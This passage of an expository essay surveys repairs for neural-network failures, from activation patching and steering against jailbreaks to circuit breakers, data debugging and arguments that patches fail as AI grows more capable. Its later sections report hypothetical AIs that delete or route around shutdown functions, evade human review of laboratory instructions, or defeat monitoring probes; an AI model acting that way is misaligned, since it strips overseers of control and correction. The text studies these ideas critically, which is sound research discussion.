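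Gating therefore succeeds in removing sinks, but whether sinks are harmful is disputed. It passes the test of new cases, since it worked in two types of model and with different amounts of training, and it has caused few known regressions. If sinks turn out to be harmless, gating should count as a better design that also removes them, rather than as a repair.

### Facts that work in one direction

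Suppose a language model's training text contains the sentence "Ada Brook wrote *The Glass Harbour*" (an invented novel) once. The model may correctly complete "Ada Brook wrote" but fail to answer "Who wrote *The Glass Harbour*?" Researchers call this failure the reversal curse.

If $A$ is the author and $B$ the book, the probability that they occur together can be split in two ways:

$$P(A,B)=P(A)\,P(B\mid A)=P(B)\,P(A\mid B)$$

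A model that had learned the joint probability $P(A,B)$ could answer in either direction. Standard training only rewards predicting later tokens from earlier ones, so the sentence "A is B" teaches $P(B\mid A)$, while the reversed question requires $P(A\mid B)$. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, therefore regard the reversal curse as an inherent failure of this objective. The size of the token representations doesn't seem to be responsible, since *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) found that small transformers still had the problem with much smaller representations.

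The obvious way to fix this with more data is to add sentences in the opposite order. This works for the facts somebody rewrites, but the number of possible questions grows quickly with the number of fields in a record. If a record has an author, title, year and publisher, there are 28 ways to ask for one field given one or more of the others. A single ordering of the record covers three of them, so a model that learned only the predictions it had practised would need at least ten orderings of every record.

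An automatic alternative is to train on a reversed copy of all the text. Kitouni and colleagues report that neither reversed tokens nor larger models make retrieval reliable, possibly because reversing the order of tokens also reverses names. The model then learns "Brook Ada", which nobody would use in a question. Their result doesn't rule out a method that changes the order of phrases but keeps names intact.

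Kitouni and colleagues had more success with objectives that don't favour one order of prediction. Across five tasks, these substantially reduced the reversal curse but did not remove it. Such an objective addresses the whole class of failures, including those involving facts that nobody has thought to reverse. Whether the improvement lasts depends on later training. If a company uses the standard objective to teach the model new facts, the model will probably be able to recall them in only one direction.

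### Scoring that rewards guessing

Language models also state falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues, describes three popular chatbots that each invented a title for Kalai's dissertation. Its central theoretical claim is that ordinary training objectives would produce errors even if the training text contained none. The argument doesn't depend on transformers or next-word prediction, so it implies that a new architecture alone would not prevent these errors.

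Kalai and colleagues also blame the way developers score finished models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It would score about 64 with about 36 wrong answers if it guessed, and 60 with no wrong answers if it admitted what it didn't know.

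A penalty for wrong answers reverses this ranking. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, a model that is right with probability $p$ can expect

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive only when $p>t$. With $t=0.75$, each wrong answer costs three points. The guessing model then scores about −44, and the honest one still scores 60.

This remedy doesn't depend on the topic of the question, so in principle it covers falsehoods that nobody has recorded. But the calculation only identifies the best policy for a model that can estimate its own $p$ accurately. A model that can't estimate $p$ reliably will still state falsehoods, and one that underestimates it will refuse questions it could have answered. A convincing test would train two copies of a model with different scoring, then compare how many falsehoods each states on unfamiliar topics and how many correct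 answers each gives up.

The theory behind such arguments also has limits. *Innovation* (2026) analyses an earlier mathematical framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in which a statement counts as a fact if the source of the training text could have produced it. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it's true. The framework's results are therefore about departing from the source, which is only partly what users mean by hallucination.

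### A penalty that did no better than ordinary training

Invariant risk minimisation, the penalty meant to stop a cow classifier from relying on grass, has been less successful. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared it with ordinary training in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) and found it did no better.

Part of the difficulty is choosing how heavily to weight the penalty. Engineers normally choose such settings by measuring accuracy on held-back examples. If those examples come from the same countries as the training photographs, where grass still predicts cows, a weak penalty tends to score better. Examples from a new country would solve this, but the method was meant for engineers who don't have such data.

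The symptom can also have several causes. A classifier can fail in a new country because of the background, the light, the camera angle or the breed of cow, and the penalty may address only some of these. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) tries to fix problems in how researchers train and test the method, so a poor result may be partly due to how they used it.

Newer tests provide no support for the penalty, though they don't test it directly. In the 2025 collection of misleading contexts, the large improvement came from synthetic training images, not from a new objective. Training on the worst-off group did beat ordinary training on the Waterbirds benchmark, but someone had to specify the groups first.

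### What the successful repairs had in common

In the successful cases, researchers had a measure close to the source of the failure, such as the training error of a deeper network, the error after a shift or the size of a token, so they could see directly whether a change had affected it. Accuracy in a new country and the number of falsehoods each have many possible causes, and removing one may hardly change the result.

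The better diagnoses predicted something besides the success of the repair. He and colleagues expected small responses in their layers, and Darcet and colleagues' account implied that outlier tokens would hold little information about their own patches. These predictions matter because a repair can work for a reason other than the one in the diagnosis, as may have happened with gated attention. The repairs did not require a complete theory of the failure. He and colleagues knew which change made deep networks trainable without knowing why those networks had been so hard to train. Adversarial examples, by contrast, have several partly confirmed theories and no comparable repair.

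None of these failures was rare. Texture sticking appeared in video after video, and any engineer who trained a very deep ordinary network would run into the problem that He and colleagues solved. Engineers didn't have to drive millions of miles to find an example, and nobody was trying to get around the fix. We can therefore learn little from these successes about strange road scenes or jailbreaks, where much of the work is finding the failure. The published examples probably also make redesigns look more successful than they are, because researchers are more likely to publish the ones that work.

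These examples refute the strong claim that a network's failures always come from its data, but not a more moderate version of it. Karpathy argued that architectures had become a standard commodity, and an engineer who trains a classifier today gets residual connections by default. Once every standard network includes a repair like this, a larger share of the remaining failures may well come from the data.

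Architectural repairs are also slow to reach users. Residual connections, alias-free filters, registers and gates all require training a new network, so anyone already using StyleGAN2 or the original DINOv2 kept the fault until they replaced the model. Of the repairs to vision transformers, only the edit to the neurons that create outlier tokens works on an already trained network.

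## Can a failure be found and repaired inside the network?

Mechanistic repair would let engineers fix an existing network by changing only the part that produces the failure. Researchers can sometimes find a place where a temporary intervention reverses a failure, but lasting changes there have worked much less well.

### From a wrong answer to a changed weight

Suppose a language model solves a school maths problem that contains "60%" but gets it wrong when "60%" is changed to "60 percent". An engineer then has two nearly identical inputs, one that works and one that fails.

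She runs the model on both versions and records its activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. Then she runs the failing version again, but at one layer she replaces its activations with those from the working version and lets the remaining layers calculate an answer. Researchers call this activation patching. Despite its name, it is a diagnostic method and doesn't repair anything. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives the right answer, the share of the damage that the swap undoes is

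$$\frac{p_{\text{patched}}-p_{\text{failing}}}{p_{\text{working}}-p_{\text{failing}}}$$

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the completion of a sentence about which city the Space Needle is in. Adding random noise to the name "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. If restoring one layer raised it to, say, 0.6, the restoration would have undone 65% of the drop.

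The engineer repeats the swap at each layer separately to find where it helps. She also needs two controls. Swapping all the layers at once shows the most that patching can restore, and inserting random numbers shows how often an answer changes by chance.

The model is still broken after patching, because patching copies activations from the working version of the problem, which a user who types "60 percent" doesn't supply. To make a lasting repair, the engineer can edit the weights at the layer she found, retrain only that layer, or add a fixed correction to its activations whenever the model runs. She then checks whether the repair also works on other rewordings and whether the model still solves the problems it solved before.

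### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

The procedure assumes that the best place to fix a failure is the place that patching identifies. Hase and colleagues tested this assumption on simple facts, such as the country in which Paris is located. A leading editing method of the time, ROME, treats a layer's weight matrix as a memory that links subjects to facts. It makes an edit of the form

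$$W'=W+\mathbf u\,\mathbf v^{\top}$$

where $\mathbf v$ picks out the subject, such as Paris, and $\mathbf u$ pushes the output towards the new fact. ROME's inventors had chosen which layer to edit partly because patching pointed to the early and middle layers on average.

Hase and colleagues used patching to locate 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, already gave correctly, then used ROME at various layers to replace each fact with a false one. If location mattered, edits should have worked better at the layers where patching found the fact. But the correlation between patching effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's usual choice, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the patching results raised this to only 94.8%.

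One reason is that ROME achieved over 96% of the possible change at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for a fact's location to explain. But the experiments also covered three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer explained less of the variation there, and adding the patching results still never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points of it.

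Hase and colleagues suggest that this happens because a transformer gathers information about a subject layer by layer, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Patching may correctly show where the model carries a fact without showing where best to change it. Patching was more useful for choosing which token to edit, since it pointed to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

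### Typos and reworded sums

GPT-J is small by current standards, and replacing a fact differs from repairing a fault. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, studied faults in newer models, which solved maths problems less reliably when the text contained typos, scanning errors or words that sound alike. They asked which layer was responsible and measured this in three ways:

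1. Sensitivity is how far a layer's activations move when the text contains errors.
2. Causality is how often patching in a layer's clean activations restores the right answer.
3. Repairability is how much accuracy improves when engineers train an adapter there, a small set of extra weights added to a few layers while the rest of the network stays fixed.

In Llama-3-8B the activations moved furthest in the late layers, but patching worked best at layer 1. In both models where patching was reliable enough to draw conclusions, it tended to work less well in layers where the activations moved further, with correlations between −0.72 and −0.88. But neighbouring layers behave so similarly that each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent layers.

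The adapters hardly repaired anything. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on problems with errors for the three models whose results the team considered interpretable.

| Model | Adapter in the first five layers | Worst group of layers | Last group of layers | Adapters in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | −1.4 | −5.3 | +0.2 | −8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.6 | −7.8 | +0.3 | −13.6 |
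| Llama-3-8B | −2.5 | −6.4 | +1.1 | −9.9 |

Labiosa and colleagues' results suggest that patching didn't identify a good place for a repair. In Phi-3.5, patching worked best at layers 1 to 8, and adapters there did some harm. But an adapter at a later layer did several times as much, so the results don't support their stronger claim that the layers flagged by diagnostics were the most damaging places for an adapter.

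They explain the harm by how adapters differ from patching. Patching inserts exactly the right activations for one problem, whereas an adapter has to learn a single correction and apply it to every input, including problems without typos. All the later layers then receive the altered activations. Their measurements fit this explanation, since early adapters changed the model's activity on clean text more than late ones did. Adapters in every layer also reduced accuracy on clean problems by 8 to 14 points.

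The same team tried a repair that added a training penalty. It seemed to raise Phi-3.5's accuracy by 7.3 points, but the gain depended on how accuracy was measured. The test cut off answers after 100 tokens and counted unfinished ones as empty, which favoured models that wrote less. With a limit of 512 tokens, the repaired model scored 3.5 points below the unrepaired one.

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, tested even milder changes to 677 maths problems, either replacing the characters' names or writing the numbers in another format. For 60 failures per model, they then replaced activations only at the words that differed, and they tried to repair the models.

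| Model | Problems solved before rewording but not after | Answers restored by patching | Answers restored by the best repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 43 of 60 (72%) | 27 of 222 (12.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 3 of 60 (5%) | 16 of 305 (5.2%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |

The best repair added a steering vector, the average difference between working and failing activations, to every run. In Qwen, retraining a few layers worked equally well. A ROME edit made Qwen slightly worse, and most edited runs produced garbled text.

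Han and colleagues conclude that some models have localised failures, which patching can identify and engineers can repair more easily, while in other models the failures are spread over many parts. Llama-3 had both the highest patching score and the highest repair rate. But with samples of this size, the gap between 12.2% and 7.2% could be chance, and three models are too few to establish a rule. The result for Qwen also depends on the diagnostic. Switching off part of a single layer restored the right answer in up to 29 of its 60 failures, although testing every layer makes it more likely that some successes were due to chance.

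Han and colleagues restored 25 answers, or 11.3% of the failures, by retraining layers 3 to 5 of Llama-3. Labiosa and colleagues found that adapters in the early layers of the same model lowered accuracy. These results can both be true because Han and colleagues counted restored answers among the failures, while Labiosa and colleagues measured accuracy over all the problems. The retraining would lower overall accuracy if it also caused new errors on more than 25 of the other 455 problems.

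### Changing neurons, layers or the whole network

A comparison of repairs should therefore count what each one breaks as well as what it fixes. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) does this for 16 methods on five image datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. Six methods adjust the whole network, usually by retraining it on selected or altered images. Two change particular layers, and eight look for faulty neurons and change their weights.

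| What the method changes | Faults repaired | Test images that became wrong | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole network | 14.82% | 1.94% | +0.17% |
| Particular layers | 5.99% | 0.94% | −0.50% |
| Particular neurons | 7.32% | 1.72% | −1.01% |

In the first two columns of figures, the repair rate is a share of the images that the network got wrong, while the regression rate is a share of all test images. One of the tested networks classified 86.22% of images correctly, so it would get 1,378 out of 10,000 wrong. At the average rates, a whole-network method would repair about 204 of these errors and introduce about 194 new ones. A neuron-level method would repair about 101 and introduce about 172.

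Small edits thus did more harm than good on average, even though changing a few neurons seems less risky than retraining the whole network. You et al. suggest that adjusting some neurons separately disrupts the way neurons work together. Superposition, in which the same units encode several features, might also make small edits harmful. The most cautious neuron-level methods did almost no damage, but they also repaired very little.

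Two of the strongest whole-network methods aren't data patches, so these averages don't show that adding data works better than internal repair. Apricot trains copies of the network on parts of the training data, then moves the original network's weights towards those of the copies that get a failing case right. Editable Training changes the training objective so that engineers can later correct individual mistakes with less damage to other answers. The third, HUDD, is closer to a data engine. It groups failures by the network's internal activity, finds typical cases in each group, and retrains the network on similar images.

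The methods also differed in how they affected robustness to adversarial examples. Editable Training preserved it most reliably and never made a network easier to attack. However, it worked on only two of the five image sets, because it lowered accuracy by more than ten percent on the others. On one of those two, 12.45% of all test images were classified correctly before the repair and incorrectly after it. HUDD often gave the best overall accuracy but consistently made networks easier to attack, possibly because it fitted them too closely to a limited set of failing cases.

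Repairs also worked less well on larger networks. Apricot repaired over 70% of faults in a small network for handwritten digits, but 2.62% in a larger one for colour photographs. On ImageNet, it damaged the network too badly to be usable. These networks all classified images, so the figures can't be transferred directly to language models. But they give no reason to expect precise repairs to get easier with size.

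### Harmless questions next to a repaired jailbreak

Repairing a language model can cause damage that is hard to notice, because it may affect only requests that resemble the repaired one. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 cases in which one of eight open models gave a usable answer to a harmful request. Each case has a neighbourhood of 29 further requests. Nineteen are harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings. The other ten are harmless, five with the same structure as the original and five with the same alarming words.

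They tested four steering methods, which they call "activation patching", although these methods change the model's behaviour and the diagnostic method only locates its source. Each adds a vector associated with refusing to the activations:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,\mathbf v$$

AST, the simplest of the methods, adds it to every request. CAST adds it only when the activations match a certain pattern, while AdaSteer and AlphaSteer adjust its strength. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are below, with MMLU as a broad test of knowledge.

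| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless neighbours answered | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | – |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | −2.50 points |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | −5.81 points |
| AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | −6.20 points |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | −0.07 points |

CAST left the MMLU score almost unchanged, but the model now refused more than a quarter of the harmless neighbours. A developer who checked only MMLU would miss this. The worst case was AST on a small Gemma model, where the share of harmless neighbours answered fell from 98.8% to 28.4%. Steering can be more selective. With AlphaSteer, a small Qwen model refused 92.5% of harmful requests and still answered 94.2% of harmless neighbours, though its MMLU score fell by almost five points.

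The wrong refusals also differed in kind. AlphaSteer made Llama refuse harmless requests, mainly those with the same structure as the harmful one, while CAST made Gemma refuse mainly those with the same words. Both repairs had spread to requests that only superficially resembled the harmful one. Few users ask such questions, so wrong refusals might be rare overall, but a security engineer or a crime novelist might get them every day.

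Canesse and colleagues tested whether repairs spread to new wordings, but nobody searched for a wording that would defeat a particular repair. The refusal rates for harmful requests would therefore probably be lower against an adaptive attacker.

### Training on internal activity

Steering corrects a model each time it runs. Engineers can also build the correction into the weights by training with an objective defined on the model's activations. Andy Zou and colleagues proposed a well-known version of this, called circuit breakers, in 2024. The idea is that many jailbreaks with different wordings lead to similar internal activity once the model starts to write a harmful answer. Training that disrupts this activity might therefore stop jailbreaks that nobody has recorded.

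Let $h_0(x)$ be the activations of the original model on text $x$, and $h_\theta(x)$ those of the model in training. In simplified form, the loss is

$$a\,\max\!\big(0,\cos(h_\theta(x_{\text{harmful}}),h_0(x_{\text{harmful}}))\big)+b\,\big\lVert h_\theta(x_{\text{harmless}})-h_0(x_{\text{harmless}})\big\rVert^2$$

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the activations on harmful text away from their old direction, which usually makes the model produce a refusal or nonsense. The second term keeps the activations on harmless text as they were. The constants $a$ and $b$ set the balance between the two terms.

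Latent adversarial training applies the familiar min-max objective inside the network. Instead of altering the prompt, the attacker in training alters the activations at some layer by a limited amount $\delta$:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $g_\theta$ stands for the layers after the point of attack, and $y$ is the answer the model should give. The attacker can adjust activations smoothly, which takes less computation than searching through combinations of words. The attacker can also produce internal states that no known prompt produces, so the training may cover prompts that attackers have yet to find.

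In later evaluations, both methods stopped many automated attacks, including some absent from training. Attackers who adapted to the defence still got harmful answers, for example by building up to a request over a long conversation. In some evaluations, the defended models also refused more harmless requests. A training objective on activations can therefore cover more of a class of failures than a list of known jailbreaks does, but neither method has eliminated the class.

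Such objectives can also fail because gradient descent satisfies them in an unintended way. Suppose engineers train a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to detect invented facts, and then train the model to lower the probe's score. The model may keep inventing facts but represent them in a way the probe can't detect. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, describes a similar problem with directly blocking what a model learns. If engineers train a model on sums written in pirate language and remove the part of each weight update that corresponds to sounding like a pirate, the model eventually learns to sound like one in another way.

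Goodfire claims to have avoided the problem with invented facts by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The probe reads the copy's activations while the copy processes the answers of the model being trained, so that model can't raise its reward by changing its own activations. According to the company, the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and the probe still worked on the finished model. The model could still learn to write falsehoods that the probe can't detect from the copy's activations, so an independent test under stronger training would be useful.

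### Choosing data by looking inside the model

Another approach examines a network's activations to diagnose failures but relies mostly on ordinary training to repair them. In 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as flattery. To find a vector, an automated procedure starts from a description of the trait, has the model produce answers that show the trait and answers that don't, and takes the difference between the two groups' average activations.

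*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes several uses for these vectors. Engineers can steer the model by subtracting a vector while it runs, or use the vector to monitor the trait. Before training, they can screen a dataset for examples that would push the model along the vector. They can also add the vector during training and remove it afterwards. If a flattery vector already makes the model flatter, its weights don't need to change to fit flattering examples, so it should flatter less once the vector is removed.

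Goodfire's data debugging extends this to traits that nobody has thought of. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, the company's research paper on the method, studied Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs of answers, each with one preferred and one rejected answer. Developers use such pairs to train a model to favour the preferred kind. The method predicts the effects of that training as follows:

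1. Run both answers in each pair through the model before training.
2. Use a sparse autoencoder to split the activity into features, and group features that tend to occur together.
3. Group pairs whose answers have similar features, whichever answer raters preferred.
4. For each group of pairs, measure which features appear more often in the preferred answers.

If $u_{i,m}$ measures how much more feature group $m$ appears in the preferred answer of pair $i$ than in the rejected one, the score for a group of pairs $B_k$ is

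$$\Delta_{k,m}=\mathbb{E}_{i\in B_k}[u_{i,m}]-\mathbb{E}_{i\notin B_k}[u_{i,m}]$$

Suppose features linked to refusing are equally common in preferred and rejected answers in most of the dataset, but for requests framed as fiction, they are much rarer in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. The score for that group would be strongly negative, which predicts that training will make the model comply with harmful requests framed as fiction.

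Bhalla and colleagues found this pattern in Dolci, and a model trained on the dataset did become less safe. Across feature groups, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in how the model's answers changed. A second version of the method, which starts from clusters of similar prompts, explained 58%. The lower figure is more relevant to rare failures, because each cluster often contains only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs. The team measured the changes on prompts from Dolci, so the figures don't show how well the predictions hold for very different requests.

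Once engineers know which unwanted trait a model is learning, they can try four corrections. They can remove the examples that teach the trait, or lower the reward for it by replacing the reward $r$ with $r-\lambda s$, where $s$ measures how strongly an answer shows the trait. They can also add the trait's vector during training, or request the trait in the training prompts and leave the request out when people use the model. To test these corrections, the researchers rewrote 5% of the training answers to mention goblins. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers, and each correction greatly reduced this. For broader traits such as cheerfulness, removing individual words from the training signal worked less well than the other three corrections.

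Here too, finding a failure did not always make it possible to fix it fully. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that correcting the training on Dolci kept the gain in general ability without the loss of safety. But the company could only partly stop the model from inventing web links on sensitive topics, and could not fully stop it from praising nonsensical ideas about physics. It expects some cases to require rewriting the data. Goodfire is selling the method as part of a product, so its reported successes need outside confirmation, but it has no commercial reason to invent these two failures.

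Data debugging combines parts of both views. Its simplest repair is to change the training examples, as the data view recommends, and Goodfire describes data as a way of programming the model. But the repair isn't a patch, because engineers can remove the stories that reward compliance before any user has received a harmful answer. If those stories cause the failure, removing them fixes it at the root.

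Critics of patching can reply that the examples alone didn't reveal the problem to Dolci's developers, who had the same 260,000 pairs and were trying to build a good dataset. A fair test would compare Goodfire's method with a language model that reads the same pairs and predicts what a model would learn from them. If the predictions were equally accurate, looking inside the network would add little. Goodfire's method also can't identify anything learned from the pairs that its features don't capture, and filtering preference data can't remove a fault the model acquired earlier in training.

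## Why might patches stop working as systems become more capable?

A root-cause fix has to keep working when engineers train a network further or replace it with a larger one. Some AI safety researchers expect patches to fail this test badly, because a more capable system can do more, including things nobody thought to forbid. Their arguments are mainly about future systems, so they rest on theory, thought experiments and a few small networks.

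### Forbidding one option at a time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, set out the best-known argument in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. He imagines an AI designed to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps take out the rubbish. Once it understands the world better, it plans to give people heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for that. It switches to cocaine, and when they penalise the known drugs, it plans to research a new one. After further patches, it plans to pay humans to administer heroin, and then to advertise it.

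The programmers block the advertising too, and the AI goes back to the rubbish. By the time it notices that it could alter people's brains so that they produce their own opiates, it is capable enough to prevent any more edits.

Let $A$ be the set of actions the system can consider, $U$ the score it gives each one, and $P_i$ the penalties its programmers have added. The system picks

$$\arg\max_{a\in A}\Big[U(a)-\sum_i P_i(a)\Big]$$

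which means the action with the highest score after penalties. A patch adds another $P_i$ but leaves $U$ alone, so whatever made heroin score highly still raises the score of similar actions. Greater capability makes $A$ larger.

Suppose a system picks the highest-scoring of ten options, which score from 10 down to 1, and people would accept only the one that scores 3. If each patch forbids one option, its programmers need seven patches before it picks the 3. Now suppose greater capability adds ten unacceptable options, which score 10.5, 9.5 and so on down to 1.5. Eight of them score higher than the acceptable option, so the programmers need eight more patches. If the number of options doubles again in the same way, they need another 16, for a total of 31. Before each gain in capability, the patched system picks the acceptable option, so tests at that point wouldn't reveal the failures that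 come later.

The number of patches grows this fast only if the new options are all bad. If the option that scores 9.5 were acceptable, the programmers would need just one new patch, for the option that scores 10.5. More capable systems find better ways to help people as well as new ways to harm them. Yudkowsky expects bad options near the top because human values are complicated and the score is a simple substitute for them. People are unlikely to choose the most extreme way to produce smiles or pleasure.

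He also limits the argument to systems that search for high-scoring actions among too many alternatives for anyone to list. In noughts and crosses, programmers could forbid the centre square and check that no other square serves the same purpose. Chess is too complicated for that, but programmers can define winning exactly, so they don't have to keep correcting the definition.

The toy example shows only that the system moves to the next-best option. That option will resemble the forbidden one if similar actions have similar effects, as they often do. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat used his program Eurisko to design fleets for a naval war game. Its designs used a rule that let damaged warships swap places with fuel ships behind the lines. The organisers made swapping slower from 1982, but Lenat wrote that their changes created more loopholes than they closed. One new design still got damaged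 ships out of the way, but did so by having them sink themselves so that they wouldn't make the fleet less agile.

### Problems that come back after every patch

In Arbital's *Patch resistance*, Yudkowsky calls a problem patch-resistant if simple fixes tend to make it reappear somewhere else, though it may still be solvable. Besides the complexity of human values, he blames instrumental convergence, the tendency of certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, to be useful for almost any goal. For example, programmers write a shutdown function, and an AI that can modify itself deletes it. They penalise the deletion, so it adds a function that restarts it after each shutdown. They penalise running after a shutdown, so it builds a separate system to continue its work. The patches fail because being switched off would still prevent the AI from reaching its goal. Yudkowsky concludes that anything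 developers patched until it worked at one level of capability "is probably going to break hard" at a much higher one.

He also describes a case in which a better idea replaced the patches. A ringing burglar alarm suggests a burglar, but not if there has just been an earthquake, which can also set off alarms. Researchers who expressed such reasoning in formal logic had to keep adding special cases. Bayesian networks, which represent what causes what, handle all these cases with one structure. A growing list of exceptions can therefore be a sign that the system represents the problem badly. But data can also supply the missing structure. Language models now draw this kind of inference after training on ordinary text, without anyone listing the exceptions.

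Yudkowsky's remedy is to approve actions instead of forbidding them. If the programmers in the toy example had approved only the option that scores 3, new options would have made no difference. But the system also couldn't have used an acceptable option that scores 9.5 until somebody had examined it.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed in the comments on the Arbital article that a system built to maximise something, with penalties added for bad solutions, "looks totally doomed". He therefore expected sensible developers to build something else. Yudkowsky thought that advanced systems would probably still search for the maximum of something. If Christiano is right, the argument rules out one design but doesn't show that trained neural networks share its flaw.

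### Can a system learn what the patches have in common?

Stuart Armstrong, who also works on AI safety, asked whether the system could learn from its patches. His example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its programmers forbid it to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one. When they forbid that too, it breaks a red one. A person would soon realise that they shouldn't break any vases. Even the first patch takes some learning, because the robot has to recognise white vases in every light and location. Armstrong wanted to know whether, given enough examples, a system could infer very different restrictions, such as a rule against imprisoning small children.

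Far fewer patches would be needed if each one generalised, for example by ruling out the chosen option and half of the other bad options that score above the acceptable one.

| Options | Patches needed if each covers one option | Patches needed if each also covers half of the other bad options |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 20 | 15 | 4 |
| 40 | 31 | 5 |

In the right-hand column, doubling the number of options adds only one patch. As with fixing road scenarios one by one or in groups, the difference depends on how many cases each correction covers. A correction can also cover too many cases and rule out the acceptable option, as when a language model patched against a jailbreak refuses harmless questions.

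A learner that prefers simple rules will generalise well if the intended rule is the simplest one that fits. For example, "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. But if people reward a system by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be simpler than any description of what they wanted. Armstrong shared this worry and asked whether a system could learn from patches rather than learn to manipulate the people who write them.

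Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, disputes the idea that a network has a fixed goal with patches around it. In his view, reward shapes how a network thinks during training but usually doesn't become something the network tries to maximise. For example, language models predict text very well, but they don't look for ways to make future text easier to predict. Pope compares them to water, which runs downhill but doesn't dig out lake beds to get lower still. If he is right, training on a correction changes $U$ itself, and the system may have no leftover preference for heroin that would make it look for a way round the penalty.

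Pope also argues that developers can control a system better when they can optimise its internals directly with gradient descent, even if they don't understand those internals. He adds that training has no opponent, so if a method gives an AI good values 99% of the time, gradient descent won't adapt to defeat it the way a hacker would.

Pope's objection is strongest against claims about what a network itself is trying to do, but Yudkowsky's argument applies to any search, including one that engineers build around a network. If an AI agent writes ten plans and carries out the one that a scoring program rates highest, the agent as a whole is maximizing a score, whatever happens inside the network. Training is also a search, and it can find weights that evade a probe even if the network has no plan to evade it.

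Networks might also become more goal-directed as they improve. Pope works on shard theory, an account of how values form during learning. Richard Ngo, who posts as ricraz, complains in *ricraz's shortform* that the theory mostly restates the common assumption that networks are collections of rules of thumb. He finds it more useful to ask whether these rules combine into larger units that pursue goals more and more consistently.

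Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, thinks that general problem-solving skill is enough to make such a patch fail. In *Truth and advantage*, he argues that developers can train an AI to avoid thoughts of deceiving them, but can't change the fact that deception would sometimes help it succeed. As the AI learns more abstract ways to think, it may come across the same advantage in a form that the training didn't cover. Soares imagines an AI that sends instructions to a biology laboratory and has been trained not to think about how to avoid human review. It notices that some instructions cause delays, turns the problem into an abstract puzzle about a network of points and connections, and solves it. The solution is to send the instructions on a particular weekday, after a dozen smaller requests, when the staff will check them less carefully. Each step is a useful technique that developers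 would not want to train away.

Soares stresses that the story is fiction, and he doesn't expect real systems to think this way. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* accepts his criticism of training against deceptive thoughts but proposes a deeper fix, specifying the AI's goals so firmly that deceiving people would not serve them. Nobody yet has a reliable way to do this.

### When the data fit more than one rule

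Pope's reply works only if training on a correction changes the right thing. In *You Are What You Eat* (2025), Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues argue that developers can't count on this. Two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, so they may behave differently on new inputs. This underdetermination argument doesn't require the network to have goals.

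Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were properly nested, as "(())" is and "()))" is not. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets of each type. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kind they were trained on. But some correctly rejected nearly all strings of the omitted kind, while others accepted nearly all of them.

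Which rule a network learned depended partly on its random starting point and partly on its depth. Networks with one layer never learned nesting, the right rule. Those with two or three layers had enough capacity to learn it, but some still learned the other rule, and nesting was more common with two layers than with three.

A few one-layer networks judged the strings omitted from training by the first bracket alone. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it misjudges half of the badly formed ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early in training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on the kind of string they were trained on. A patch could fail in the same way, by suppressing a faulty rule in familiar situations and leaving it intact elsewhere.

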